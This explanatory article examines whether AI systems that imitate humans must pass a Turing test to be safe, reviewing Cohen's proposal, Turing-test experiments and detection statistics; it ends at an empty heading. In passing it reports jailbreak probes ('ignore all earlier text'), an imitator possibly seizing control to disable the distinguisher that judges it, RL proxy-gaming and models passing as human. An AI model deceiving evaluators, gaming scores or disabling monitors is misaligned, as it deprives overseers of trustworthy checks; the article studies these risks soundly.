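# Human Imitations and the Turing Test: Must an AI System Pass as Human to Be Safe?

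## What is a human imitation, and why ask whether it could pass a Turing test?

A human imitation is an AI system trained to do what a particular person or group of people would do in the same situation. In many other plans for advanced AI, the designers choose a result they want, and the training procedure searches for behaviour that brings it about. For about a decade, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing great harm, have argued that copying people is less dangerous because very few people, despite their faults, try to take over the world.

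It is not obvious how closely an AI system would have to imitate a human to be safe. The best-known measure is the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and tries to tell it from a person.

### Copying a person and chasing a score

At any moment, a program that answers its owner's email has a history (the messages so far, the calendar and the replies already sent) and must choose an action, which here means a reply or silence. A *policy* is the rule for choosing, and it assigns a probability to each possible action given the history. The notation π(a | h) means the probability that the policy π gives to action a after history h. People have policies too. When invited to a meeting on Friday afternoon, the owner might accept six times in ten, decline three times and ignore the invitation once, and those frequencies are a small part of the owner's policy.

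*Imitation learning* gives the program a policy by fitting it to a record of what the owner did. The training procedure works through the old correspondence and adjusts the policy so that the replies the owner really sent become more probable. Over n recorded replies, it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ)

With enough data, the policy that does best on this sum is the owner's own, which includes neglecting one in ten Friday invitations. The formula does not include what happened after a reply was sent.

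*Reinforcement learning* (RL) instead trains the program on the consequences of its messages. The program sends messages and receives a score, say one point for every reply, and training shifts the policy toward whatever scored higher. The owner's habits play no part in this. If alarming subject lines get more replies, the program drifts toward writing them. If a vague question draws three puzzled follow-ups where a clear one draws a single answer, the program learns to write vague questions. The owner wanted neither result, but the number of replies was only a stand-in for a goal that is much harder to write down.

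Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, though people did not call it that. In his examples, object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. He counted RL among the exceptions, along with game-playing programs that pursue an externally defined objective. He added that, outside very simple domains, engineers already struggled to define rewards that produce the behaviour they want.

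### Turing's game and its descendants

The British mathematician Alan Turing described his test in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He also guessed that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

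A comment under the forum post *The flawed Turing test* compares Turing's design to a school examination without a curriculum or a pass mark. The interrogator may ask about anything, so the machine's builders cannot prepare it for a fixed syllabus. There is also no fixed passing score, because a human takes the same test at the same time and sets the standard.

Researchers now run the test in two main forms. In the three-party form, which is closest to the 1950 description, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and must say which is the human. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they should pick the machine in about half the games. A machine that is picked clearly more than half the time is also distinguishable, because the judges have found a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one witness, which may be a human or a machine,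 and decides which it is. Turing came close to this version in a 1952 BBC discussion, where he imagined a jury that questions one hidden party at a time. This form is easier to run, but its results are harder to interpret because judges have no live human to compare with and must rely on their own idea of how machines talk. The share of machines they call human therefore means little unless we also know how often they call real people human.

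Turing meant passing the test to be sufficient for thinking, not necessary. In his 1950 paper, he conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, but lose the game because it did so very differently from a human. This did not worry him because he was interested in the machines that would win. It is a much bigger problem when the test is applied to safety, because somebody may want to build a machine that would lose.

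### A household at a computer

The question in its present form goes back to 2019, when Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, published a short post called *Just Imitate Humans?* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In his proposal, several people share a house with a computer. The computer presents them with images, audio and video, and they respond by typing. Each keystroke counts as an action, and whatever they receive between actions counts as an observation. They can work together, and they can take turns so that everyone gets time off. Cohen specified that they can also be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

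A learning program estimates the household's policy from the recording. In the idealised version, which assumes unlimited computing power, the program starts with a large set of candidate policies that includes the household's true one, and picks the most probable candidate given the data and its prior assumptions. Once the operators are satisfied with the estimate, they freeze it, and the system stops learning. A frozen policy takes less computing power to run because the computer no longer has to keep track of many rival hypotheses about the household. Cohen acknowledged that real engineers would have to use approximations at every step.

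The software could run much faster than a person thinks, and its operators could run a great many copies of it. Cohen wondered whether enough of these workers could keep anyone from building an unfriendly AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human-level ability in all areas), either through worldwide coordination and preventive policing or by establishing a single dominant authority. When a commenter asked how many it would take, he said he was pretty sure that seven billion would be enough, with one monitoring each person on Earth, and thought that discussion might persuade him that a thousand would do. He did not claim to have shown that the plan was workable. Running the frozen policy seemed safe to him if the recording was long enough, and he asked readers for their intuitions.

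### The exchange

The most persistent of those readers appears to have been Wei Dai. The commenter tells Cohen that he has written a separate post about one of the ideas under discussion, choosing at random which questions humans answer for training and which the machine answers for use. Dai (2019) published *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, whose title fits that description, in September of that year.

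He argued in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that a human imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than human-level AI of some kind, so building one should take more computing power and much more specific data. An imitation has to reproduce people in detail whatever job it is doing, including their quirks and irrelevant memories, while an RL system can model them coarsely wherever its task allows. A less scrupulous team could therefore build a dangerous system before the careful team had a safe one. Cohen replied that the imitation only has to be accurate in the situations it will actually encounter, and that any system able to take over the world would need a good model of human strategic thinking anyway.

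This dispute depends on what counts as an "accurate enough" imitation. Dai asked whether the copies would think of themselves as humans, whether each would imitate one person or some kind of average, whether they would have childhood memories, and how close their outward behaviour would be to a real human's across various kinds of input.

Cohen's general answer was that the imitations would output actions "with approximately the same probabilities" as the humans would. Asked about outward behaviour, he said he assumed the imitation could pass the Turing test, but that he could imagine systems that "couldn't quite do that while still being safe and decently capable." He did not elaborate on this second point, and Dai's next questions went elsewhere, but it affects the strength of Dai's argument about cost. That argument has real force if safety requires a copy that nobody can tell from the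 original, but if a looser copy is enough, more systems would qualify and the cost may be lower.

The rest of the exchange shows that "close to a human" can only be measured against a reference point. Cohen explained that the training data could include a label for each household. An operator who wanted the system to act like the people in the second household, rather than a blend of everyone, would put that household's label in front of the observation. Dai asked whether such a system would give a different name each time it was asked. Cohen answered that, within a household, the name would change as often as the people changed shifts. A judge in an ordinary Turing test, which usually compares the machine with no particular human, would find that very odd. But Cohen's proposal compares the system with the specific people in one household, whose answers through the same keyboard would change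 in the same way, so a judge making that comparison would have nothing to object to.

### Why the absence of a score matters

Safety researchers are interested in imitation mainly because it doesn't reward the system for results. An RL system gets better at earning its score, and wherever that score differs from what the designers wanted, greater ability makes the resulting behavior worse. The email program with the alarming subject lines is a nuisance, but a far more capable program with an equally careless score could cause a catastrophe. One response is to repair the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which frames the task as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, keeps RL and proposes to learn the reward function from the user's feedback. Imitation needs no such reward function. Training still maximizes a number, the sum of log-probabilities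 given earlier, but that number is computed from existing recordings, which the program's future emails can't change.

Christiano thought that the imitative methods he listed might stop working when scaled up, and that engineers would then replace or augment them, but he did not expect the methods to become dangerous. Cohen and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind later defended the safety of imitation at length in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter observe that most of these arguments concern a subroutine inside the imitator. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* gives an example of what critics fear: a program that copies human decisions may pick up the human habit of planning but not the limits that humans put on it.

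*Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, an August 2019 forum post that links to Cohen's, notes that human imitations can be faster and cheaper than humans but not smarter, which puts them at a disadvantage against AI agents without that limit.

Engineers can reintroduce the score if they use the Turing test carelessly. One way to train an imitation is to reward it for fooling a *distinguisher*, a program meant to tell its output from the human's. In the thread under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen first responded to a scheme of this type by saying that the imitation would have an incentive to take over the world in order to shut the distinguisher off. He withdrew this in an edit, at least for the networks of the day, because the distinguisher affects them only through small corrections during training. He was unsure whether the incentive might return with distinguishers built differently. Applying the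 Turing test after training creates no such incentive as long as the result does not feed back into the system.

### Three questions in one remark

Cohen's answer to Dai combines several questions that should be treated separately. One is what passing the test shows. A judge who fails to spot the machine in five minutes of chat has seen only a small part of its behaviour, and the household's copies would work for years on jobs that are nothing like chat.

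The copies that Cohen described would write code and report to their bosses, and only some of that work depends on passing for a person. An imitation that has never seen a conversation about childhood might fail only at such conversations.

An imitation might not need to match a human exactly, and Cohen thought small errors were mostly harmless. But a judge could catch one machine because its small talk is dull and another because it plans further ahead than any human would. Both machines fail the test, and only the dull one resembles the system Cohen said he could imagine.

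## Do current AI systems pass a Turing test?

Several language models can now pass for human in short typed conversations with strangers, provided someone first tells them what kind of person to play. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The evidence is good for chats of up to 15 minutes, but much weaker for longer conversations, for speech, and for judges who know the person the machine is imitating.

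### The San Diego experiments

The best evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) described two experiments with five-minute chats. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, added a third experiment with 15-minute chats.

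All three experiments used the three-party form of the test. The interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen, and each witness tried to persuade the interrogator that it was the human. Messages were limited to 300 characters. When time ran out, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. In the five-minute experiments, each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

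Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data and could not quietly change them afterwards. The five-minute experiments had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 15-minute experiment had another 205 Prolific participants, for a total of 489. The median conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, so a typical interrogator decided after reading about four messages from each witness.

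The table below gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A dash marks a combination that Jones and Bergen did not test.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
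| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

If interrogators simply guessed, any machine would appear to pass. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators judged it to be the human in only 23% of the five-minute games, so they could usually tell a crude machine from a person. Some of those it fooled said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

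Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B passed with the persona prompt, although its results differed considerably between the two groups of interrogators. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people it competed with. They could not pick out the human, but a score so far above 50% is also a sign that the model behaved differently from the human participants.

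### The persona prompt

A prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator gives a language model before the conversation starts. In their shorter prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it information a human participant would have, such as the rules of the game, recent news and, for the undergraduates' games, the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt included the same information and a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after it worked best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

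With the shorter prompt, which left out the character, GPT-4.5 was judged human 36% of the time, down from 73%, and LLaMa 38%, down from 56%. The undergraduates could reliably tell both models from a human, but the Prolific participants could not. Neither group found this version of GPT-4.5 significantly more convincing than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. These are fair points about what the models can do, but the scores with the shorter prompt show that the models did not come up with a convincing manner on their own, even when they knew the aim of the game. Bergen made the same distinction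 in a UC San Diego news article, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he said that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take.

A more recent experiment suggests that this second ability may be improving. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model play its part credibly. The model proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who types quickly on a phone. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details, and warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. Segersven and Henttonen used this prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match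 the length of the human's answer.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. This result met the criterion for a pass that the researchers had set in advance. The sample was small, though, so the result doesn't rule out that judges would be right about two times in three. The length instruction may also have helped the machine by removing a clue.

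### What the judges asked

Turing imagined interrogators who would ask about chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61% of the games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and asked the witness whether it was human in 19%.

Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore all earlier text). Neither approach was among the most popular. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models were trained on so many descriptions of being in love, or of wind on the face, that they can easily answer such questions. Jones and Bergen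 could not tell whether the strange messages exposed the machine or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

A witness's ignorance was a good sign that the witness was human, and interrogators who based their verdicts on it were right more often than most. To pass, a machine must therefore hide much of its knowledge, which is an odd requirement for a system meant to do useful work.

In Finland, judges took colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human in 23 of the question rounds, and they were right in only two, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to another social group, language had been the most reliable giveaway. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a result depends partly on what judges believe machines can do. A pass may therefore reflect the judges' outdated beliefs, and the same machine might fail once people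 learn that it can write colloquial Finnish.

Judges with special knowledge may have an advantage over ordinary judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the facts and slang of the sport right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen's interrogators learned little from questions about human experience, but most of them shared no specialist experience with the witnesses.

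### A test closer to Turing's instructions

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as literally as possible and got a very different result. The researchers set no time limit. They also ran Turing's original parlour game with a man and a woman, because on their reading a machine passes only if interrogators do no better against it than against the man.

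The team ran 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. It kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine game because Turing had said interrogators should not be experts on machines. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the part of a student at the university. The team prompted it to write up to two sentences at a time in formal language, deny being a robot and make frequent grammatical mistakes.

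GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed the test. All but one of the 37 interrogators identified it as the computer, while in the man-woman game 16 of 37 identified the man, which is no better than guessing. Interrogators took an average of about 14 minutes to decide about the machine and 24 to decide about the man, and only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

Temtsin and colleagues used these results to criticise earlier claims that language models had passed. They objected to the five-minute limit, pointing out that it came from Turing's forecast and was never a rule of the test. They also objected to tests with a single witness, for which Turing gave no benchmark. In a 2024 test of that kind, also by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because it was above half, but the same judges identified real people as human 67% of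 the time.

Temtsin and colleagues also objected to the characters that machines play. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its poor conversation. Temtsin and colleagues thought Goostman strongly resembled the character in the 2024 test, a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously.

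Their paper does not discuss the later three-party experiments, and only some of its criticism applies to them. Those experiments compare the machine with a real person, so Jones and Bergen can reply that an excuse for being dull is not enough, because the machine has to seem more human than half the people it is compared with. The time limit probably does not explain the opposite results either. Temtsin and colleagues found no link between the length of a game and the interrogator's accuracy, and GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, also did badly in San Diego's five-minute games without a persona. An older model and a stiff, formal prompt seem likelier causes, but nobody has tested both prompts on both models to separate their effects.

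### Longer conversations and speech

Temtsin and colleagues recommend a time limit of 24 to 34 minutes, or 14 to 23 minutes if experimenters skip the man-woman game and compare the machine with chance. Jones and Bergen's third experiment just reaches the lower end of the shorter range. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, only marginally above chance. LLaMa again scored 56%, so the extra ten minutes did not help interrogators detect it.

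The Finnish games lasted much longer, from 30 to 100 minutes, but the conversations were short. Every participant judged one pair of witnesses while answering questions from someone else, and the median judge asked only five questions.

Speech appears to be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and reply aloud, human judges correctly classified roughly 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but only about 70% of those between two people. Nine AI models also served as judges. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the human judges, and the best model was right 63% of the time. A program may therefore be a poor distinguisher, at least for speech.

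The best-known proposal for a much stricter test comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who thinks none will. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, administers the bet. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The judges must not know the human candidates, and all four candidates may invent their life stories.

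The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

Kurzweil can call for a session at any time if he pays for it, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the outcome. The question stays open until the end of 2029, and 525 forecasters together give a computer an 85% chance of passing. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question expected an AI to pass a long test with informed and adversarial judges around May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033.

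No one appears to have published a test this strict on any of the most capable models of 2026, so it is unknown whether one could pass as human for two hours with a determined judge. It is also unclear how much better a determined judge would do than others. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. They propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct answers and letting judges practise with feedback.

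### People who know the original

The machines in these tests could pose as any invented person. Imitating the household in Michael Cohen's proposal would be harder, because the imitation should act as those particular people would, and someone who knew them might notice when it did not.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested an AI imitation of the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, a personality test, a description of his writing style and access to an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024. At each turn, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages closest to the current chat and used them to write its reply. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues. In 20 rounds, they chatted for up to ten minutes with him and the imitation, and in 10 rounds they chatted with the imitation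 and a friend pretending to be him.

Judges chose the real man over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over his friends in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. With so few rounds, 13 of 20 is consistent with friends spotting the copy 80% of the time, but also with their being unable to spot it at all. When groups of three acquaintances played without a machine, the judges did not do very well either, identifying the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

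The rules also made the impostor harder to detect. Wellyanto and colleagues gave players a topic to discuss, partly to prevent the questions about shared memories that a suspicious friend would ask, such as what one had given the other for a birthday. They cite another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from a person they knew. Current methods failed when acquaintances judged them but did far better when strangers did.

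In all these experiments, each judge talked to the machine only once, in a session lasting minutes. No judge returned the next day to check whether it remembered the conversation or kept to the same story. Nor did anyone compare the machine's work with a person's on tasks other than conversation. The closest these games came to shared work was a planning exercise in *Who are you?*, in which the players had ten minutes to discuss how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

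## What does passing an imitation test prove?

A Turing test measures how often judges can tell an imitation from the human it imitates. Anyone who plans to use the imitation wants to infer from this how far its behaviour differs from the human's. This is fairly easy when the judges do well, because their success rate sets a minimum for the difference. When they do badly, the difference may be small, but it may also be large and hard to notice, or appear only in situations that never came up in the test.

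### Two measures of difference

The owner of the email program accepts six out of every ten Friday invitations, declines three and ignores one. Suppose the program has learned to accept seven, decline three and ignore none.

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outcomes, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it. Here the owner accepts with probability 0.6 and the program with probability 0.7. No other set of replies has a wider gap, so TV is 0.1. Adding up the gaps for all the separate outcomes and halving the total gives the same answer:

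TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

TV is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never do the same thing.

*KL divergence* measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, predicts samples from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is infinite when the program is used to predict samples from the owner, because the owner sometimes ignores an invitation and the program gives that outcome a probability of zero. When the owner's policy is used to predict samples from the program, the result is only about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), because the program never does anything the owner would not.

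The order of P and Q in the KL divergence matters a great deal for safety. A second program might copy the owner almost perfectly, except that it ignores slightly fewer invitations and, one time in a thousand, forwards the whole inbox to a stranger. TV is 0.001. The KL divergence with the owner as the source is also about 0.001, because the program predicts the owner's actions very well. With the program as the source, the divergence is infinite, because the owner would never forward the inbox.

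Imitation learning trains the program to make the owner's recorded replies as probable as possible. Given enough data, this also minimises the first of these two divergences, KL(owner‖program), which heavily penalises a program for ruling out something the owner does but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things the owner never does.

### The best possible judge

Suppose a judge sees a single Friday reply, knows both policies exactly, and thinks it equally likely that the owner or the first program wrote it. Her best rule is to name whichever source was more likely to produce that reply. If she sees an acceptance, she names the program, and she is wrong whenever the owner accepted, which happens in 30% of all rounds. A refusal is equally likely from either, so she guesses, and she is wrong in another 15% of rounds. Silence can only come from the owner, so she makes no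 errors there. In total she is wrong in 45% of rounds and right in 55%.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the general result for essays. With even odds beforehand, the best possible judge of a single text is right with this probability:

½ + TV/2

No judge can do better, because the texts do not contain enough information to tell the sources apart. If TV is 0, the judge can only guess at random. She can be right every time only if TV is 1, which means that the two sources could never produce the same text.

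By the same formula, a judge who is right 75% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.5, but a judge who is right 50% of the time shows only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two policies. A pass therefore gives an upper bound on TV only if the judges were as good as possible. With ordinary judges, it supports the narrower claim that people no better at judging, asking the same kinds of questions, would not do much better than chance.

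The judge's questions affect TV because TV is a distance between two sets of possible transcripts, which depend partly on what the judge asks. Schnell treats a judge's strategy as a rule for choosing each question based on the answers so far. Each strategy has its own TV, and the best adaptive strategy is always at least as good as the best fixed questionnaire.

A longer transcript also makes an imitation easier to detect. One Friday reply gives the best judge only a 55% chance of being right. If she sees 50 replies, she can look for an invitation that went unanswered. The owner would answer all 50 only about once in 200 times, while the program always does, so she will be right more than 99% of the time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.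 The best judge can therefore eventually detect any lasting difference, and an imitation that works for years will produce a very long transcript. The program that forwards inboxes is harder to catch, because it has a 95% chance of getting through 50 replies without forwarding one.

### Why a perfect copy scores 50%

If the human and the machine in a three-party test have identical policies, swapping them doesn't change what the judge sees, so any method of choosing between them, even an expert's, has a 50% chance of being right.

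Judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt for the human in 73% of San Diego's five-minute games, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly picked out the machine in only 27%, so reversing their verdicts would have identified it 73% of the time. The persona prompt included instructions never to end a sentence with a full stop and to keep most replies under five words. This may help explain the errors, because the judges may have expected that style from people more often than people used it.

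It is possible to estimate how large the difference must have been. Comparing two transcripts is a little easier than judging one (in the Friday example, the best judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 56.5%). Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit for detectors that also applies to a judge comparing two independent texts. In the form given by Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024) in *Decoding the AI Pen*, the limit is:

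½ + TV − TV²/2

For accuracy to reach 73%, the total variation distance (TV) must be at least 0.27. By the same calculation, LLaMa's 56% requires a TV of only about 0.06. Someone who wants a faithful imitation should therefore find LLaMa's score more encouraging than GPT-4.5's, although either system could differ from humans by much more than the judges detected.

### How many rounds are enough?

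Scores also vary by luck. Suppose that judges can really pick out the machine 55% of the time. An experimenter who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the judges' advantage needs this many rounds:

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two risks, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%.

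Few Turing tests are that large. With 36 games, as in Finland, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction. Segersven and Henttonen also collected 178 verdicts during those games: 37% were correct, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. Because the same 36 judges gave all 178 verdicts, they are much weaker evidence than 178 independent rounds would be.

If a machine passes whenever judges fail to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, a small experiment is easier to pass than a large one. A better rule would require the experimenter to show that the judges' accuracy is below some ceiling, such as 55%. But even with perfect judges, that ceiling would allow a total variation distance of up to 0.1 between the machine's behavior and that of the human it imitates, so in as many as one conversation in ten, the machine could do something the human would never do.

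Catastrophes might be so rare that counting wrong guesses is of little use. Counting bad events makes more sense, but it also takes many rounds. Suppose testers watch 1,000 rounds and nothing terrible happens. If the true rate of terrible events is p per round, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which only falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n rounds without an event, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

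A rate of up to 0.3% means up to 3,000 bad events in a million uses. Michael Cohen thought that a thousand copies of his household might be enough to police the development of AI. If each copy made a thousand decisions a day, together they would make a million a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million rounds without a bad event. They would also have to recognise every bad event and draw their rounds from the same situations that the copies would face at work.

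### Stronger judges

A better judge can identify the AI more often from the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of transcripts from San Diego's five-minute games to other judges, who could read the conversations but not ask questions. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89.4%.

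| Judge | Machines with persona prompt | All machines without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 39.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0% | 95.8% |

The persona prompt may not account for the whole gap, because the machines without it included ELIZA and GPT-4o, which the interrogators usually caught. The prompt probably made both the people and the two language models worse at spotting machines, though it affected the models less. It had little effect on GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in word choice. GPTZero classified 77.4% of transcripts correctly when given one at a time, so TV between the human and machine transcripts in this collection was at least about 0.55. Even in those short chats, the machines that passed in San Diego were far from faithful imitations.

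GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of games, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. GPTZero learned the statistical patterns of modern language models' text, which ELIZA's text lacks. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on text from those machines, so they might do worse against newer machines.

Trained detectors have also beaten untrained readers on ordinary prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person's self-description was written by AI, and were right only 50–52% of the time. Elsewhere, training has raised readers' accuracy to about 55%, although people who use language models for writing every day do much better.

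*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher accuracy for the newest models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Those two rates imply a TV of about 0.97 for that collection. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about equally well (one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes it). The documents, which included essays, news and fiction, averaged about 750 words, so the figure does not carry over to short chats with a model told to pass as a person. On a smaller sample, accuracy at recognising who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a machine that passes with today's best judges may fail with later ones.

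The newest models can also recognise particular people from their writing. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users without a list of candidates. A model like that could act as a judge familiar with the person being imitated, but only for people who have published a lot. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, could name fewer than 2% of the authors it had described as completely unfamiliar.

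People are sometimes better than machines at telling humans from AI. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were right 72% of the time, while the AI examiners did worse and often mistook machines for humans. People also beat AI judges at recognising synthetic speech in *Human or Machine?*. A careful tester would use several kinds of judge, since each may detect something the others miss.

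Testers also have to measure how often a judge mistakes the real human for an AI. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The detectors would have flagged a perfect imitation of those students just as often. A detector's results count against an imitation only if it flags the imitation more or less often than it flags the person.

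### Fooling the judge and copying the person

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting language models could make them harder to detect. They asked nine openly available models to imitate particular users' replies to social media posts, then trained a classifier to tell the real replies from the artificial ones. When the models had only a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Giving them examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made them harder to detect. So did generating 20 replies and keeping the one a separate program rated most human. Even then, the classifier did better than chance.

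As the replies became harder to detect, they also became less like what the user had written. Pagan and colleagues measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means the same. On Bluesky, one of the three networks, choosing the most human-looking of the 20 replies gave a typical similarity of 0.32, while choosing the reply closest in meaning to the real one gave 0.51. The two methods picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. Most of these models were small, and better ones might write replies that are both hard to detect and close in meaning. But a system can learn to fool a detector without learning to do what the person would do, and the second ability is what matters for safety.

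TV has a similar drawback because it doesn't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. A program that always writes "okay" where its owner writes "ok" could have a TV close to 1 over a long correspondence and still be safe. The program that forwards inboxes is dangerous but has a TV of only 0.001 per invitation, so a good detector would catch the harmless program long before the dangerous one.

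### Questions nobody asked

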